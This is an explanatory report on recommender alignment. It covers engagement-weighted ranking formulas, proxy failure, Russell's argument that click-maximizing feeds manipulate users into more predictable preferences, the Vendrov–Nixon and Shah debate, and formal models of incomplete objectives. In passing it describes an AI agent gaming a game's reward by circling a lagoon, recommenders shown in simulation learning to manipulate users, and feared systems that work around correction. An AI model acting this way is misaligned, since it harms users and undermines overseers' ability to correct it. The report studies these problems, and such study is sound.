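# Recommender system alignment as common ground for fairness and safety researchers

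## How recommenders rank content, and what fairness and safety researchers asked about them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user, usually without a search query. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023), and they also pick news stories, films, products and job openings. Most rank items mainly by how much engagement each is likely to produce, a practice called engagement optimization. Engagement here means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

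Recommender alignment is the problem of matching what recommender systems recommend to the goals of users, designers and society. The term comes from the alignment problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects want when nobody can fully specify it. From about 2019, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators began to describe engagement-driven feeds as a case of this problem that had already reached the public. Other researchers, who studied discrimination and similar harms from algorithms in use, had their own reasons to study the same feeds.

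### How a feed is ranked

Platforms rank content in much the same way, though details differ. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC as well as from universities, describes the process. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Many platforms then make one more pass to stop a single topic or source from filling the screen.

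Twitter published figures for its own version in 2023. For each request, it selected about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user didn't follow. A neural network then estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement with each candidate. The process took under 1.5 seconds and ran about five billion times a day.

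Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the ranking model estimates the probability of a user's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity is also based mostly on behaviour, so two users count as similar if they engaged with the same things. Engineers build very little knowledge of psychology into the model, and it has no common sense.

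To get from ten probabilities to one score, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(\text{user}, \text{post}) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{user takes action } k \text{ if shown the post})$$

The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company choose the weights $w_k$, so they decide that a reply counts for more than a like.

Suppose there are only two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and a reply with a weight of 10, and two posts to rank. The model estimates that this user has a 0.10 probability of liking the first post, which is calm, and a 0.005 probability of replying to it. For the second post, which is angry, it estimates both probabilities at 0.03.

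| Post | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Angry | 1 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 | 0.33 |

The formula ranks the angry post first, though the user is more than three times as likely to like the calm one. The order would be the same even if the user said they preferred to see the calm one, because the formula has no term for stated preferences.

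The order depends heavily on the reply weight. At 2.8 the two posts tie, and below that the calm post wins. The probabilities in the example are invented and on the high side. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The ten-to-one ratio of replies to likes, however, matches the working weights X published on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to a post. Earlier weights favoured replies even more. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that when Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a file that valued a like at half a retweet and a reply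 at 27 retweets. That makes a reply worth 54 likes, and with those weights the angry post would beat the calm one by 1.65 to 0.37.

Real formulas also contain negative terms. In X's August 2026 weights, as Antipov reports them, a tap on "not interested" counts for −43.2, muting the author for −58.8 and reporting the post for −234. The report weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a very large weight they would hardly affect the score. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this.

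If a like counts as 1 on X's scale, "not interested" counts as −86.4. The angry post in the example leads by 0.18, so it would lose that lead if its predicted chance of a "not interested" tap were about 0.2 percentage points higher than the calm post's. A user who dislikes angry posts can therefore push them down by tapping the button, but pushes them up by writing a furious reply.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the same code, lists several adjustments that X makes after computing the sum. For example, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author, and by 0.625 if it is the second post by the same author. If the user didn't follow the author of the angry post, its score would drop to about 0.25 and it would still rank first.

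These weights change often. Twitter kept its weights in a separate file for that reason, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* In *X AI Algorithm Update*, Mick, a user who follows each release of X's code, read it as showing that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone to −55.72. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note from X that predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. He could not confirm that this exclusion was switched on. If it is, X treats some replies as weak evidence of whether a post was worth showing.

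### Engagement as a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. Platforms want advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps some civic good, but these goals don't help software choose between two posts in a fraction of a second, because nobody can trace a user's decision to stay or leave next year back to one choice of post. Engagement is a practical proxy because the system gets feedback on every post it shows, as Narayanan says in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Companies also have a commercial reason to use it, according to another essay from the institute, because session length and return visits represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

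Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours, produced in the ordinary use of a platform, that people *think* correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation may be good on average but fail badly in particular cases, and optimising for engagement tends to weaken it. They compare this to teaching to the test. When exam scores decide a pupil's future, teachers prepare pupils for the exam, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of what the pupil knows. Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law.

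Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and uploaders learned to make lurid thumbnails for videos that people closed at once. The company then switched to expected watch time, which is also a proxy, but a better one. Facebook's best-known attempt at a better proxy went worse. In 2018 it introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of likes, comments and other responses, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. The company wanted to show users more from friends and family and less from brands and media. According to Narayanan, it found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that outrage and division were gaining reach. Facebook had taken comments as a sign of meaningful contact, but people also comment when they are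 furious.

Economists use the term revealed preferences for what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences for what they say they want when asked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, because it treats each interaction with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. A comment on a furious post therefore counts as evidence that the user wants such posts. The ranked feed does well on this measure. Experiments inside Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a reverse-chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

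Engagement can be a poor guide to what users want. People can linger on a post or reply angrily without reflection, so a system trained on such reactions may learn their impulses better than their considered wishes. Behaviour also depends on what was on offer, since someone can click on the least bad item in a poor list. When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets, the users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. More recently, Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* described a study of X in which the feed drifted further from users' stated personal values as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour.

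Stated preferences also have problems. Answers shift with the wording of a question, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Platforms can survey only a small fraction of users, so they have many orders of magnitude more clicks than survey answers. Some companies, including YouTube, train a model on the answers they have to predict how other users would respond. Stray and colleagues consider this a promising way to align recommenders, but they warn that a predicted answer is another proxy and needs continual checking against real answers.

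Even a perfect record of what each user wants would omit other people affected by the ranking. The score in the formula concerns one viewer's response to one post. It has no term for the effect on the person an angry post is about, or on a musician whose songs the system rarely shows to anyone.

### Fairness research and safety research around 2019

Fairness researchers study how algorithmic systems now in use distribute benefits and harms between people and groups. This report uses the term to include the wider AI ethics community, much of which would not call all of its work fairness. Two investigations shaped the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*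 showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Both investigations were audits, in which researchers run or observe a system on many people and compare its errors across groups. Fairness researchers also wrote formal definitions of equal treatment, interviewed people affected by these systems, and drew on law, sociology and history. Their main venue was the conference now named FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which began in 2018. When they studied recommenders, they asked questions such as whether a job advertisement reached women as often as men, and whether creators got a fair share of attention.

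Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, including future ones much more capable than today's, from pursuing objectives that nobody intended. In 2016 their examples were mostly small and artificial. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Safety researchers worried that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong objective would do something similar in the world, where nobody could start over. They worked with mathematical models, experiments in simple simulated environments and long arguments about systems that did not exist yet. They published at machine learning conferences and workshops, but much of their discussion took place on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which few fairness researchers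 read.

CHAI belonged to the safety side. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Its central proposal was that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it, largely from people's behaviour. Such a machine needs a good account of how people act against their own wishes, so the gap between behaviour and preference was a technical question at CHAI well before anyone there worked on social media. Jonathan Stray, first author on the 2022 synthesis of human values in recommenders, worked at the center.

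Relations between the two communities were often poor. Many fairness researchers thought talk of superintelligent machines was speculation that drew money and press attention away from people whom algorithms were already hurting. Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, made this case in the *New York Times* in 2016 and added that those who worried most about a machine takeover were mostly affluent white men, whom biased software was least likely to harm. Safety researchers seldom denied the present harms, but they tended to regard them as smaller than the loss of human control over AI and as a problem others were already handling. They also doubted that fixing a face classifier would teach anyone how to control a system more capable than its makers. Differences in method widened the divide, since reviewers in one field would find little of use in the other's work, such as proofs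 about imaginary agents or audits of court software. In 2019, however, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, called the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake.

Although social media feeds were an unlikely shared subject for fairness and safety researchers, people from both groups worked on them over the next several years, sometimes on the same papers. This report examines why the subject attracted both groups and whether their joint work succeeded.

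## The claim that engagement optimization is a small-scale alignment failure

Two texts from 2019 argue that engagement-driven feeds are a small alignment failure. In a passage in the first chapter of his book, Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks gets more clicks by changing its users. In a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people compare the world's problems to decide which most deserve work, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that recommenders were a good place to practise alignment. Most of their case would hold even if Russell were wrong.

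### Russell's argument from predictability

Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), warns that a machine more intelligent than its makers would achieve whatever objective they gave it, even a wrong one. He offers social media as a foretaste, produced by algorithms that aren't particularly intelligent. His reasoning takes about a page:

1. Feed algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items they present.
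2. A more predictable user yields more clicks, because the algorithm can pick items that this user is likely to click on.
3. What users see can change what they want, and so how predictable they are.
4. An algorithm that maximizes a reward learns to change its environment in ways that raise the reward. Here the environment is the user's mind.
5. People with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
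6. The algorithm therefore tends to make its users more extreme.

Russell blames this process, with some human help, for the resurgence of fascism and potentially for the end of the European Union and NATO. Ashton and Franklin (2022) name Russell's passage as the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

An invented example shows how a recommender could get more clicks by making users more predictable. Ann clicks on 5% of posts on any subject. Bob clicks on half of the posts that attack one political party and on nothing else. Those attacks make up 10% of all posts, so Ann and Bob would both click 5% of the time if posts were shown at random. The recommender can't do better than 5% with Ann, but it can get 50% from Bob by showing him only attacks on that party. If it turned Ann into someone like Bob, it could increase her click rate tenfold.

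Whether a recommender would try to change Ann's tastes depends on how far ahead it optimizes. Suppose the change takes 200 posts, and Ann clicks on 1% of them because she doesn't like them yet. A myopic recommender, which optimizes only the next response, would never show her the first one. A long-horizon recommender optimizes engagement over many future steps. If it counted clicks over the next 1,000 posts, it would predict 50 clicks from leaving her tastes alone and 402 from changing them (2 during the change, then half of the remaining 800).

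The ranking formula in the previous section has no term for how a post will affect what the user clicks on next month. Russell has in mind a recommender with a longer horizon. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that the algorithm represents each person only as a click history, perhaps the last 100 or 1,000 interactions. It learns a policy, or rule for choosing the next item from that history, that maximizes clicks over the long term. Facebook has at least experimented with something similar for its notifications, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A company could also favour long-term effects without software that plans, by running several versions of a ranker for months and keeping the one that retains the most users.

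The premise about extreme views is a claim about people, and Russell supports it with little more than the remark that it isn't easy to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on. Devoted football fans and knitters are presumably predictable too. If so, the argument implies that recommender systems would push users towards whatever narrow taste is easiest to create, which need not be political.

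Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems did. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be very small compared with both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may make their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want.

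He asked the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name zdgroff, where a commenter called reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. Users may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, but the algorithm would have shown them the same posts even if their views had not changed. Both explanations predict extreme feeds, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart, but they imply different remedies. If reallyeli is right, limiting how far ahead recommenders plan would not help, because a myopic recommender does much the same damage.

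Russell has made the claim with varying confidence. In August 2019 he, Olaf Groth and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, published an article in *Wired* that called for a regulator of algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. They argued that feeds can modify people's preferences and so should go through something like clinical trials before release, according to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019). In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell cites the *Wired* article and repeats that feed algorithms will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, but he now says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. In the World Economic Forum interview, he acknowledged that the platforms hold the data that could settle the question and that the outside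 evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. His statement that the algorithms had learnt to manipulate people rested on mathematical models. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, a Berkeley team that included Russell has shown such manipulation with simulated users. This shows that a recommender could learn to manipulate people, but doesn't establish that any platform's recommender has.

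Russell's own remedy, machines that learn what people want from their behaviour, has the same problem. If such a machine can also change what people want, it can satisfy them by making them easier to satisfy. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists this as an open problem, along with whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be by 2035.

### Vendrov and Nixon's case for working on recommenders

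In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on 7 May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon define their subject as "any work that leads widely used recommender systems to align better with user values". By values they mean roughly what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They imagine a recommender that would let users describe a goal in ordinary language, such as getting fit or seeing more of friends, and would adjust its suggestions slightly in response. Another would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between topics such as politics, sport and entertainment, and let them set the division they prefer.

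This definition covers only users. A commenter pointed out that researchers who study fair ranking ask whether a system serves the people it ranks, such as job applicants. A recommender could meet Vendrov and Nixon's definition and still hide qualified women from recruiters, if the recruiters were happy with the results.

Vendrov and Nixon worked on recommenders mainly because they expected it to help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most of what people can do. They thought recommenders and AGI shared several technical problems. Both have to withstand deliberate manipulation, and Facebook, Google Search and Twitter are under constant attack from intelligence agencies and marketers with more resources than any internal test team. Both need to learn as much as possible from scarce, high-quality human feedback, and language can carry far more of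 it than clicks. Both have to explain their choices and ask people what they want. Alignment researchers mostly worked in small simulated worlds, but recommenders had billions of users, so working on them would show researchers much sooner which ideas failed.

The post then uses a method from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, to compare the problem with others. The method scores a problem on its scale, how few people work on it, and how much of it extra work would solve. For scale, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and similar services, or 100 million person-years a year. If better recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would be 1 million quality-adjusted life years a year, each equal to a year of life in full health. They guessed that fewer than 100 people worked on the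 problem full-time, and that another 100 could solve much of it within a few years.

| | Better time on recommenders | Lower risk from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem, in QALYs a year | 1 million | 3 billion |
| Share that aligned recommenders would remove | "a large fraction", perhaps all | 0.01–0.1% |
| Resulting benefit, in QALYs a year | up to 1 million | 300,000 to 3 million |
| Total score in the post | 20–23 | 23–26 |

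The benefit row multiplies the two rows above it, which Vendrov and Nixon did not do. This makes the two benefits about equally large, although their scores put the AGI benefit ahead. To get the figure of 0.01–0.1%, they guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI alignment problem and multiplied this by 1%, which was 80,000 Hours' estimate of how much AI risk would fall if spending on reducing it doubled. It is hard to see why they included the 1%, and without it the AGI benefit would be a hundred times larger. Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and he and Nixon could imagine the 1–10% being 0.1% or 90%.

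They also asked why companies hadn't already aligned their recommenders if users would benefit so much. They answered that the research was too difficult and risky for any one company to fund, but that companies would rush in once somebody showed it could work, as Google did after academics built AlexNet, the 2012 program that transformed image recognition. They estimated that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make this happen three years sooner. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender didn't know what "aligned" meant in measurable terms. The commenter added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so its goals differ from its customers' only if people pay for things they don't want. Another commenter called the matter a political problem, not a research problem, an objection that a later section discusses.

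Vendrov and Nixon worried that successfully aligning recommenders might do harm. Well-behaved recommenders could give people false confidence in AI generally, which would be dangerous if the methods stopped working on more capable systems. The methods that let a company reduce anger would also let it increase anger. A recommender that reduces anger without accounting for the reasons behind it might suppress justified anger, such as the public's anger over the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina.

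### Rohin Shah's objections

The most detailed criticism came in 2021 from Rohin Shah, who had joined DeepMind's AGI safety team after a doctorate at CHAI on AI systems that learn what a user wants. In the comments under the post, he went through the four sources that Vendrov and Nixon had linked as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which he disregarded on principle. One seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and he saw no connection to the claim about damaged relationships that it was cited to support. The last linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, and he asked why this should be attributed to recommenders when email could just as easily be the cause. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

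Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a change will help or hurt. If a company trains a model on users' considered judgments, as Vendrov and Nixon would like, but can afford too few of them, the model may give a high score to something terrible that was absent from its training data, such as posts that encourage suicide. Users may strip out all the fun they consider unvirtuous and then find that they no longer enjoy the product. If the company lets users make requests in ordinary language, they may ask for proof of how awful the other side is.

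In another of his examples, a company lets outsiders inspect its recommender, they find gender biases, and the bad publicity forces the company to scrap the system. Everyone is then worse off, because any replacement would also be biased by some measure. Many fairness researchers would have said that finding such biases was the reason to open up the system.

Shah also rejected the argument from shared technical problems. He wrote on the Alignment Forum that people who want to align AGI should work on that directly. He considered the core of the alignment problem to be that a system acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations. Recommenders don't do this, so he expected few lessons from them. He still thought their huge scale could be reason enough to work on them, and he liked *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, a paper on making political conflict more constructive, as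 an example.

Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific harms was weak and speculative, and a note saying so was added to the post in October 2021. He denied that the main argument depended on that evidence. He thought some changes, such as optimizing for what users think on reflection and opening the systems to researchers, would very probably do good even if recommenders were causing no particular damage. He called Shah's point about planning the crux. He said that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex, new sequences of actions towards an objective in a changing world. Shah asked how he knew this, and said he thought most such systems just repeated what had worked before, with possible exceptions such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

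Shah made the stronger argument about harm, as Vendrov more or less admitted. On planning, neither offered evidence from a working recommender, and they partly had different failures in mind. Optimizing a bad proxy takes no planning. The formula in the previous section, for example, ranks the angry post first by simple arithmetic. But many safety researchers worry most about a system that works around people's attempts to correct it, which would take something like planning. They can learn little about that from a system that only scores and sorts posts.

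### Three separate claims

Arguments that engagement optimization is a small-scale alignment failure often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that recommenders harm people, that the harm comes from a wrong objective, and that researchers would learn something about advanced AI by fixing the objective.

Harm is always relative to an alternative, such as a reverse-chronological feed or no feed. The most direct evidence of harm comes from field experiments, in which researchers change what real users see and then measure their attitudes or wellbeing. Audits can show that a feed contained more anger than the alternative, but not how that anger affected users. For many fairness researchers, evidence of harm is enough to justify action. A job advertisement that fails to reach women harms them whether the cause is a wrong objective, skewed data or an advertiser's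 choice.

Blaming the objective requires more evidence, because the same harm can occur without a recommender. Shah recalled an interview in which Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, agreed that WhatsApp had terrible effects, although the interviewer had just pointed out that it had neither advertisements nor a recommender. Partisan television also changes people's views. Surveys that compare what a feed promotes with what its users say they want, such as the one Milli and colleagues ran on Twitter, can show that the objective departs from users' wishes, but not that it causes harm. To show that, researchers have to change the objective, leave everything else alone and see whether the harm shrinks, and only some of the field experiments come close to doing so. Formal models and simulations show what a wrong objective could do under stated assumptions, including whether Russell's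 mechanism can work at all.

No study of recommenders alone can establish that the lessons apply to advanced AI. Even if a wrong objective causes harm on a platform, the fix may be specific to that platform, such as giving replies less weight in the ranking. It would be evidence of transfer if researchers first understood a failure in feeds and then found it in a different kind of system, or if the same remedy worked in both. Chatbots trained on their users' approval are the most direct test so far, because they also optimize a proxy based on people's reactions.

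## Formal models of optimizing the wrong measure

A proof that optimizing a proxy does harm holds only under its assumptions, but it is more useful than a general worry because researchers can check those assumptions against a real platform.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who both worked at CHAI, modelled a person who hands a task to a machine. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can describe only some of these attributes to the machine, which then maximizes a score based on those alone.

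Their example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose a person's true utility is √a + √b, where a and b are two attributes whose sum can be at most 10, and the proxy rewards only a. Both attributes start at 2. The machine can first raise a to 8 by using the spare resource, without reducing b. After that, it can raise a only by taking from b. An extra unit of b is now worth twice as much to the person as an extra unit of a, so each further step lowers the person's utility, but the machine continues until b reaches 0.

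| a | b | Utility with roots (√a + √b) | Utility with logarithms (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit as b approaches 0 |

With square roots, the person ends up slightly better off than at the start, but worse off than if the machine had stopped at (8, 2), and well short of the 4.47 available at (5, 5). With logarithms, the person loses another 2.30 each time the machine cuts b to a tenth, and a can't make up for the loss because it never exceeds 10. Logarithms suit things that people cannot do without, such as food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with King Midas, who had unlimited gold but no food.

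They prove a general version for any number of attributes. Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 express the resource limit. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that for every u the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

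is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than u. This holds, for example, if each attribute has diminishing returns of a suitable kind. Compactness is necessary for the guarantee as well as sufficient.

The possible damage from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall. In the example with roots, b cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited. The same is true of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed, where utility is the sum of the four attributes and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility peaks at 20, when each attribute is 5, and drops to about 14.1 when the system has put everything into revenue and engagement quality. It goes no lower, because negative diversity would use up the resource just as positive diversity does. The theorem's unlimited loss therefore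 depends on the empirical question of whether something like community well-being has a floor.

They propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. In the example, b would stay at 2 and the machine would stop at (8, 2). The second is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always rewards what matters most at that moment. At (8, 2) the person would start rewarding b, and would stop the machine at (5, 5). Revision works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If it can destroy b for almost no gain in a, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.

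Both remedies require information that the designers lacked. They left community well-being out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it, and a machine can't protect it without some way of detecting it. A person also can't revise the proxy at the right moment without seeing every attribute.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about much more capable machines. They prove that specifying a safe objective in advance would take a prohibitive amount of information if the objective were then fixed. Designers would have to identify a safe outcome and a long list of alternatives, because most of these outcomes would turn out to be unattainable. The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is too pessimistic, though they argue that relaxing the assumption helps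 little. They also prove that a machine of limited ability can do good with a poor objective. This is consistent with a feed being useful for years despite optimizing a crude proxy, and it is a reason not to apply their conclusion about catastrophe to today's recommenders. They leave open how much continually revising the objective would help.

### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades, because no employment contract can cover everything an employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that objectives for machines are incomplete for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, spelling out every term costs too much, and some of what matters can't be verified. People who sign contracts often plan to renegotiate when they know more, and designers can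 likewise plan to revise an objective.

The economics also implies that it can be better to reward the measurable part of a job less strongly than one could, to avoid drawing effort away from the rest. For example, mechanics who are paid for each completed repair may tell customers they need repairs they don't. For a feed, this would mean giving clicks less weight *because* they are so easy to count.

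Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply what is missing. A worker paid only to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract doesn't mention vases, while a robot with the same incentive will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on such outside norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison with contracts to language models.

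Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also classify fairness and bias in machine learning as alignment problems. For example, an employer may want software to distinguish applicants by ability but not by gender or race, and the software's objective may fail to express this. By that definition, fairness and safety researchers were already working on the same problem in 2018, although the definition alone gave neither group a reason to read the other's papers.

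### Users who stay longer than they want to

The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model knows what they want and acts on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead model users who act against their own wishes. They compare such a user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips and hopes that the host won't refill it. Like a kind host, the platform aims to make its users happy but sees only what they do.

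Each user has a thoughtful part and an impulsive part. The thoughtful part decides whether to open the app, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the impulsive part moves straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. The thoughtful part stays interested with probability q, and while it is interested each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The expected length of a session and its expected net value are

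$$\text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they watched after they had had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the same engagement can mean very different things:

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
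| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, at which point the user watches ten items and gets no net value from them. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, so the company would see sessions grow steadily and then the user suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero net value.

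In this model, if moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge. Engagement is a nearly perfect measure of value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Even without impulsiveness, engagement can be a misleading measure, for instance when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short video.

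In this model, a company whose only goal is its users' happiness can still make them worse off, because it misreads their behaviour. A subscription business such as Netflix could therefore have the same problem as one that sells advertising.

A platform needs other observations to tell good engagement from bad. It can survey users after sessions to check whether longer ones leave them more satisfied, or ask how long they meant to stay (five items out of nine in the second row of the table). It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest moreish content. It can also insert a break, which has little effect on users who are still interested but lets the others leave. None of these is a safe target in itself, because regretted time falls to zero if nobody visits. Other researchers have tried to estimate value directly from behavioural data, as a later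 section describes.

Users can also try to correct the algorithm themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users who choose whether to engage with an item but not how long they then stay. Suppose a user spends ten minutes on each tempting video she starts and two on each better one. She has to refuse more than 80% of the tempting videos before an engagement-maximizing algorithm will show her the better ones instead. She gives up some enjoyment with each refusal, so the effort is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. This supports offering a "not interested" button, provided that the ranking gives it real weight.

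### Staff who revise objectives and users who leave

The theorem about unlimited loss concerns a machine that optimizes one fixed proxy forever, but platforms don't work that way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes four levels of objective. The lowest level is the weights in the ranking formula. The levels above it are experiments of a week or two used to decide whether to launch a change, comparisons over six to twelve months used to judge a team's work, and company goals such as revenue and daily users.

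The short-term effect of a ranking change is sometimes the opposite of its long-term effect, so a short experiment can mislead. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered and grown by three months. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

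When platform staff correct a proxy, the process resembles the periodic revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But the person in their model sees every attribute, while platform staff mostly see whether users come back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom affect well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Staff can therefore correct a proxy that drives users away but miss one that slowly harms a community whose members keep returning.

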